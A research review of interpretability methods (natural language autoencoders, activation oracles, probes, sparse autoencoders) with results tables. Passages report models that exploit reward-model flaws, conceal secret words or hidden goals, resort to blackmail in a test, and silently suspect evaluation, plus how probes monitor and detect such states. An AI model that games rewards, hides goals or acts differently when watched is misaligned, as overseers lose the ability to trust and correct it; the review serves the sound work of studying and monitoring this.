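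Explanations can be useful even when most of their claims are wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, gave explanations from four released NLAs to another language model. It had to identify properties of the original text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the true continuation from ten candidates. With the source text in front of it, the same model also checked each claim. These are the results, in percent:

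| Subject model | Properties identified | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

An explanation with several wrong names and quotations can still clearly identify one continuation out of ten. The last column includes claims that the source neither confirms nor contradicts, so some of the claims it counts may be true.

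It is unclear how training affects the error rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three smaller models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, but the explanations also became more informative.

### Starting from false statements

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, which Denamganaï summarises, tested whether reinforcement learning would correct a verbalizer that had learned to write falsehoods. The experimenters used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs. One began with the usual summaries. For the other, they asked Claude to identify the relevant features of each text and then write something related to them but false. Claude later judged the finished explanations against 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text:

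| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

At first, a reconstructor trained on the false summaries reached an FVE of only 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one trained on normal summaries. Reinforcement learning closed almost all of this gap, but more than 99% of the claims remained implausible. It also made the normally initialised NLA less accurate.

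Reinforcement learning did remove other unwanted content. In another run, every starting summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space and, because it was the same for every hidden state, could not help the reconstructor tell them apart. A false claim can still help the reconstructor if it varies with the hidden state.

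The experimenters proposed two explanations for the high FVE. The first is that a few true fragments account for most of it. Even when instructed to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the NLA trained on its output did too. For a passage about strength training that broke off at "exer", the verbalizer wrongly described a book but gave the final fragment correctly. Earlier tests had found that removing the last paragraph of an explanation, which describes the final token, ruined reconstruction, while removing the others made little difference. An NLA that began with only the last paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67.

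Irrelevant text does affect the reconstructor, however. *Some observations about NLA explanations* examined the released NLA for Gemma 3 12B and found that replacing paragraphs with ones from a random explanation was consistently worse than removing them.

The second proposed explanation is that the false statements are informative. Claude may produce one kind of false statement for a recipe and another for a legal notice, and the reconstructor can learn which kind goes with which text. This would be a larger-scale version of the reversed singular–plural code. The experiment does not show how much each explanation contributes, but scoring the text with an independently trained reconstructor could help separate them.

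A quick follow-up suggests that many kinds of text can satisfy the objective. The verbalizer first learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the input, though badly. After reinforcement learning, it wrote loose imitations of the source and reached an FVE of 0.67. A reconstructor given the exact 64 tokens reached 0.81. Encoding those tokens takes at most about 1,100 bits, so an accurate quotation would easily fit within the bottleneck and score better than the descriptions.

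The replication used one fairly small model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's configuration. Its normal NLA was also much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, although its FVE was higher (0.70 versus 0.61). The 0.7% figure therefore cannot be carried over to Claude. But a single case is enough to show that a high FVE does not guarantee that the text is true when read as ordinary English. A high FVE shows only that the text contains information about the hidden state that the reconstructor can use.

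The problem is greater for claims about reasoning. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation that links a hidden state to words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to locate the state, so the claim about a decision could be false or missing without making reconstruction worse. Readers can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they need a different test for a claim about what the model is deciding.

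### Editing the explanation to change the output

One such test is an intervention in the subject model, which an NLA makes fairly easy. The experimenter edits the explanation, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and takes the difference between the two results:

$$\Delta = R(t_{\text{edited}}) - R(t_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

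The subject model then continues from *h′* instead of *h*, with α setting the strength of the change.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet. The line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the explanation mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the second line with that word. They edited the explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". At sufficient strength, the resulting vector stopped the model from ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the lines were incoherent.

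Adding a vector that represents mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did, even though the edit named no odd number. The set-up was fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers before any edit.

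Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld agree that the hidden state affects the choice but say it need not be a belief. The added vector might act like a new instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The test also covers only the words that changed, because what the original and edited explanations share largely cancels out in Δ. Successful steering is therefore no evidence for the other claims in the text.

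### Detecting unspoken suspicion of a test

No one can directly observe whether a model suspects that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect this suspicion and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the explanation for any of those tokens referred to a test.

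The first comparison was between evaluations and ordinary use. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. It reached 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but was below 1% in conversations from real Claude users, according to Anthropic. It appeared in two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's coding tool, both about designing evaluations.

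For the second manipulation, they took a vector that represented being tested and either added it to the model's hidden states or subtracted it from them. Adding it raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. Awareness then fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were within noise.

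The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript is flagged if any one of its 50 explanations mentions a test. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent, the rule would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts. The method can also miss suspicion. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the explanations showed suspicion of a test less often than the model's own words did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model suspects a test.

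All three results show that the explanations track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld argue that this difference might be the artificial style of the prompts or the format of a benchmark, either of which would respond to the same manipulations. The results also don't show that detecting unspoken awareness requires text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might also meet their criteria for detecting it. An NLA has the advantage that no one needs to decide in advance what to look for.

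That advantage matters more in an audit, where the investigator may have no idea what is wrong. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a version of Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With an NLA, the auditor found this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the documents that described those flaws. Some of its answer may have come from those traces instead of the hidden state, as sometimes happens with activation oracles. This makes the finding weaker evidence about what the hidden state contained, though it is still useful to an auditor.

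### Rewarding something other than reconstruction

Lek and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the squared error. When both the hidden state and the estimate have length one, the lowest expected loss for an explanation *t* is

$$2 - 2\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid t]\big\rVert$$

The loss depends only on the average of the hidden states that fit the explanation. Suppose there are four equally likely states, pointing up, down, left and right. An explanation that describes the state as horizontal rules out two of them and so conveys one bit. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the loss is 2 with or without the explanation.

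Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the hidden state and has the reconstructor remove it with the help of the text. If the noisy vector lies between up and right, the word "horizontal" identifies right as the correct direction and earns a reward. Compared with their own standard NLAs, Flow-NLA reduced unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B. Its explanations were about as useful as the standard ones for Gemma and nearly as useful for Qwen. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, and the new reward does not check them against the source either.

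A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added such a reward for the last 50 steps of training, using another language model to judge the claims. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts injected into the hidden state. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The judge could check only claims that can be verified from the text, so this does not solve the problem of claims about the model's reasoning.

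They also found good evidence that explanations can contain information the subject model does not report when asked. Qwen3-8B had to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read NLA explanations of its own hidden states than when it read the document. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the document alone, so the explanations contained only information that a stronger reader could infer from it.

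More training did not always improve the explanations for such purposes. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 runs and found that every score improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for determining when a book was written and which method the model had used to solve a mathematics problem. Selecting the version with the highest FVE would therefore have given worse explanations for both tasks.

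## Probes as baselines for other methods

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check probes themselves, but researchers now often use probes to check other methods. A probe on the hidden states shows how much information was there before compression. On classification tasks, a probe is a baseline that takes little compute and that a newer method has to beat. When a question-answering decoder misses something, a probe can help show whether the hidden states contained it.

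### What passes through a model's own outputs

Experimenters built the bottlenecks described so far, but a language model also compresses its hidden states when it turns the last one into logits and then into a word. Fedzechkina and colleagues used probes to measure what information remains after this compression.

Their yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere, went to three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B). Most of the tests used 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders, along with noisy and blurred copies. They trained linear probes to predict the same attributes from three sources:

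- **Hidden states.** These came from the layer where the probe did best.
- **A tuned-lens trajectory.** A tuned lens is a logit lens with an extra learned transformation for each layer. It gives an estimate of the final logits from any layer, and the trajectory consists of the estimates for "yes" and "no" at every layer, or 66 to 82 numbers in all.
- **The top final logits.** These were the logits of the *k* tokens that scored highest anywhere in the training data.

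These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first two columns are accuracies in percent, averaged over the possible answers, and the last is the average error in counting the background objects:

| What the probe received | Colour of the queried object | Size of the queried object | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 85 | 89 | 0.60 |
| Yes/no trajectory | 62 | 81 | 1.13 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" | 14 | 56 | 1.78 |
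| As many final logits as the trajectory has numbers | 85 | 81 | 1.27 |
| About 500 to 600 final logits | 85 | 87 | 0.84 |
| Only the 20 highest logits for each question | 48 | 67 | 1.55 |
| Guessing | 12 | 50 | 2.00 |

The hidden-state row is a baseline for interpreting the others. On its own, a score of 14% for colour from two logits could mean that the model never encoded the colour. But a probe on the hidden state reached 85%, so the hidden state contained the information and the two logits did not retain it. Several dozen logits contained as much information about colour as the probe could find in the hidden state.

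Some of this is unsurprising, because the question often names the colour. But attributes of the object that the question did not mention were also decodable, though less accurately, and no question mentioned the background. Photographs gave similar results. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen's hidden state could still detect whether the picture included a person with 94% accuracy. A probe on just the "yes" and "no" logits did no better than chance, but one on several hundred logits reached 92%.

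The form of the last layer helps explain why the logits reveal so much. Since each logit is the final hidden state *h* (after normalisation) times one row *w* of the readout matrix, a linear probe that gives a weight *a* to each of *k* logits computes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j\,(w_j^{\top} h) \;=\; \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j w_j\Big)^{\!\top} h$$

This is a linear probe on the hidden state, except that its direction must be a combination of *k* rows of the matrix. The choice of direction grows from almost none with two rows to a great deal with several hundred, and nothing in the model's training penalises the extra information.

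The figures still depend on the probe. A small convolutional network cut the trajectory's counting error from 1.13 to 0.94, so the trajectory contained some information that the linear probe missed. The hidden-state scores are also lower limits on what the states contain. For the colours, sizes, materials and shapes of Qwen's background objects, they ranged from 65% to 87%, where guessing gives 50%, although Fedzechkina and colleagues describe them as near the ceiling. The paper also overstates what the "yes" and "no" logits convey about image noise. On the generated scenes, probes on these two logits identified the type of noise only 37% to 51% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

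The row with 20 logits simulates what many commercial interfaces show users. Probes trained on these logits did better than chance with only 100 training queries, and improved little beyond about 5,000. Someone who sees only the logits for an unrelated question could therefore learn something about a picture another person uploaded.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

If one latent (dictionary entry) of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) corresponds to the concept an experimenter wants to detect, a probe on the latents should need fewer labelled examples than a probe on the hidden state. The SAE might make information about the concept easier for the probe to use, although it cannot add any.

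In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had run on the front page. They used the hidden state at the last token of each text, from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative training examples. The standard methods included logistic regression on the whole hidden state and an MLP.

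With so many methods to try, an SAE probe will sometimes have the best test score by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose methods as a practitioner must, before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options, and took the difference as the value of having SAEs. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

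The researchers expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, so they cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. This corrupts the validation data too, so they compared one fixed SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average.

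The SAE probe also tended to do worse on eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 in French because it did not respond to the French phrase.

### How a weak baseline can create an advantage

An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. However, the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. They therefore added an attention probe, which learns where in the text to look:

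$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v^{\top} h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(q^{\top} h_t)$$

In an attention probe, *q* sets the weight of each position *t*, and *v* determines what the probe reads there. When attention probes were included in the comparison, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent gain had come from reading more positions.

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) report a better result for SAEs from experiments on a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. SAE probes that used each latent's highest value generally beat last-token probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. Taking the highest value of each entry in the raw hidden states did not help, probably because individual entries need not mean anything. But Tillman and Mossing did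 not train attention probes, so we don't know how much of the SAE probes' advantage would remain against a better ordinary probe. The SAE probes also generalised worse than last-token probes in two of four tests with a new language or text format.

Their most data-efficient method changed the hidden states instead of the probe. They added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the last hidden state. The question makes the subject model more likely to collect the relevant information at that position, but the model has to process the text again.

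The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) agrees that the choice of baseline matters, but cautions that pooling may not explain all the conflicting results on SAE probes, because the studies also used different classifiers and methods of selecting features.

Ordinary probes could clearly outperform other methods and still be unreliable. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both linear probes and SAEs fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. If a model represents more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, a label that is linear in the concepts may not be linear in the hidden state.

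### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers also commonly use classification accuracy to judge whether an SAE's latents correspond to real features of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined this use in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applying the same reasoning that led earlier researchers to probe randomly initialised networks. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as a fully trained one, the score is not evidence that training found anything meaningful.

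An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which stores the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B. In one version they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and in another they fixed the decoder's weights instead. In a third, they let the decoder's directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at or above 0.8.

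The third version came close to ordinary SAEs on every measure. In one comparison it explained 79% of the variance in the hidden states, against 85% for an ordinary SAE. Its latents were about as easy to describe in words, and editing them changed specific facts in the model's output about as precisely.

A cosine of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for learning, so this result is less surprising than it seems. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a useful direction perpendicular to the start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional hidden-state space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The encoder in this version was also free to learn.

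The SAEs with a fully random encoder or decoder are a better test. Fixing the decoder at random values cut the explained variance to 58%, and doing the same to the encoder cut it to 60%. Both changes also lowered the editing score from 0.72–0.74 to about 0.6. But a probe that classified texts from a single latent was right 70% of the time with the random decoder, the same as with a normal SAE, and 65% of the time with the random encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. With 73,728 latents to choose from, and labels to guide the choice, some latent is likely to track the concept by chance. A good score on this test is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Reconstruction and editing scores separate trained SAEs from those with a fully random part, but hardly separate them from the third version.

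Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues present all these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

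### When an oracle misses what a probe finds

If an activation oracle doesn't mention a concept, the hidden states may not contain it, or the oracle may have failed to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used probes to distinguish these explanations. It fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book), with four versions for each word. It then trained oracles on the copies' hidden states.

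An oracle trained on the "leaf" model became worse at finding "leaf". On the models trained only to give hints about their word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

Linear probes on the fine-tuned models' hidden states, averaged over the response, identified the secret word with more than 98% accuracy at each of three layers. But each model had only one secret word, and responses from the same 20 models appeared in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise the model from traces that fine-tuning left in its hidden states, and to predict its word from that, so the high accuracy does not show that the oracle overlooked a word present in the hidden states. Accuracy was just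 as high when the models were answering unrelated questions, such as arithmetic problems, which fits this explanation. The paper acknowledges that the probe results do not rule it out.

The remedy is to test the probe on models it was not trained on. An additional experiment partly did this by training probes under one set of conditions and testing them under others, including on models with a different style of fine-tuning. The paper takes the results as evidence that information about the word carries over. However, the different model versions for each word were trained on much of the same text, so they could share some traces of it.

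The oracle trained on the original Qwen is a better check here than the probe. It had never trained on the fine-tuned models, so it could not have memorised their traces, yet it usually named the word. The hidden states therefore contained the word in a form that an oracle could express.

To find out where the other oracles lost this information, the experimenters probed the oracles' own hidden states. Near the end of the "leaf" oracle, a probe could identify the subject model's secret word 93% of the time when that model had been giving hints, almost the same as for the original oracle. But when the secret was "leaf", the final output step ranked "leaf" 8,788th among all tokens, compared with third for the original oracle. These probes may also be detecting the fine-tuned models instead of the words. Undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made it considerably more likely to give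 the right word, which is firmer evidence that fine-tuning changed how the oracle reports the concept.

Another test used a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Both oracles received hidden states from the same model, so the blind spot must have come from the oracles. A plausible reason is that a concept present in every training example never helps the oracle choose between answers, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

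### What makes a comparison fair

*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares a probe with an activation oracle at detecting when models deny having a hidden goal, and notes that the comparison was uneven. The oracle received hidden states from all 64 layers at every position, while the probe received them from six layers and only for the last exchange. The oracle could also do far more computation. But it had trained on the original model's hidden states, not on those of the altered models it had to read. These differences favour opposite sides, so the scores alone cannot show which method reads hidden states better.

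The probe and the method compared with it should therefore use the same positions and layers, or researchers should choose these separately for each method using validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that researchers should put as much work into the baseline as into the new method. They point to a study in which SAE probes had several refinements but were compared only with single-token probes.

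The choice of metric can also favour one method over another. Bauer and colleagues recommend AUROC for yes-or-no questions because accuracy penalises oracles that answer "No" to almost everything.

Labels are harder to equalise, because experimenters train a probe on labelled examples of the question used in the test, whereas an oracle or a concept decoder usually has to answer without any. Li and colleagues' test with invented facts favoured the probe for this reason. Giving the oracle the same kind of training can make the comparison fairer. Bauer and colleagues tried this on a set of narrow tasks, and their oracles still did not outperform simple linear probes.

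Another way is to account for the number of labels a probe needs. Tillman and Mossing plotted each probe's score against the number of positive examples it had trained on, and compared it with asking GPT-4o about the text, which takes no labels. Asking GPT-4o worked better when the probes had few examples, but the probes overtook it when they had enough.

Probes sometimes need very few examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied cases where examples of a model's misbehaviour are rare but examples of ordinary behaviour are plentiful. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many as there were positive ones, raised the best probes' average AUROC by about 0.05. They fixed the probes' settings in advance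 because they had no positive examples to spare for validation.

Even a probe that needs only three examples requires someone to know what to look for, so an oracle can be useful even if a probe outperforms it. When the probe does better, the hidden states probably contained the answer in an easily readable form, unless the probe relied on a shortcut. When the oracle does better, it may have read the hidden states more effectively, but it may also have used its own knowledge or positions that the probe did not receive.

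### Probes as detectors

Much of the dispute over probes was about what they reveal about the network, which matters less when a company only wants to know which requests to block. A detector is useful if it flags attacks and leaves other requests alone, whether or not the model represents or uses the concept of a cyberattack. It even helps if the probe does some of the computation itself. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests on Gemini contains an MLP and ten attention heads. Such a probe would be hard to justify in a study of what a network has learned about grammar, because the probe could learn the grammar itself.

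The relevant measures are missed attacks, false alarms and cost. Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates into a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Detector | Weighted error | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised as stories |
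|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 2.0 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 6.2 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 3.5 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 21.9 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 3.9 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |

The long prompts ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens, mostly computer code. The linear probe missed nearly all the harmful requests in them because it averages over the whole prompt, and a 100-token request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens contributes one part in 9,000 to that average. A probe that uses the highest token scores instead finds the request, but some of the many harmless tokens will also score highly. The selected probe, in the last row, averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, which avoids most missed requests and most false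 alarms.

Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Flash, and the combination cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone.

A detector that relies on shortcuts can still fail when the requests change, so Kramár and colleagues tested every detector on types of data that differed from the training data. The last column of the table shows the need for these tests, since the selected probe missed twice as many of the disguised attacks as Flash did.

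What a probe has learned matters again when it is meant to detect a state of the model, such as dishonesty. A probe trained on true and false answers might detect only that an answer is wrong. For their honesty probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only questions the model had answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie, so a false answer to one of them is more likely to be a lie than a mistake.
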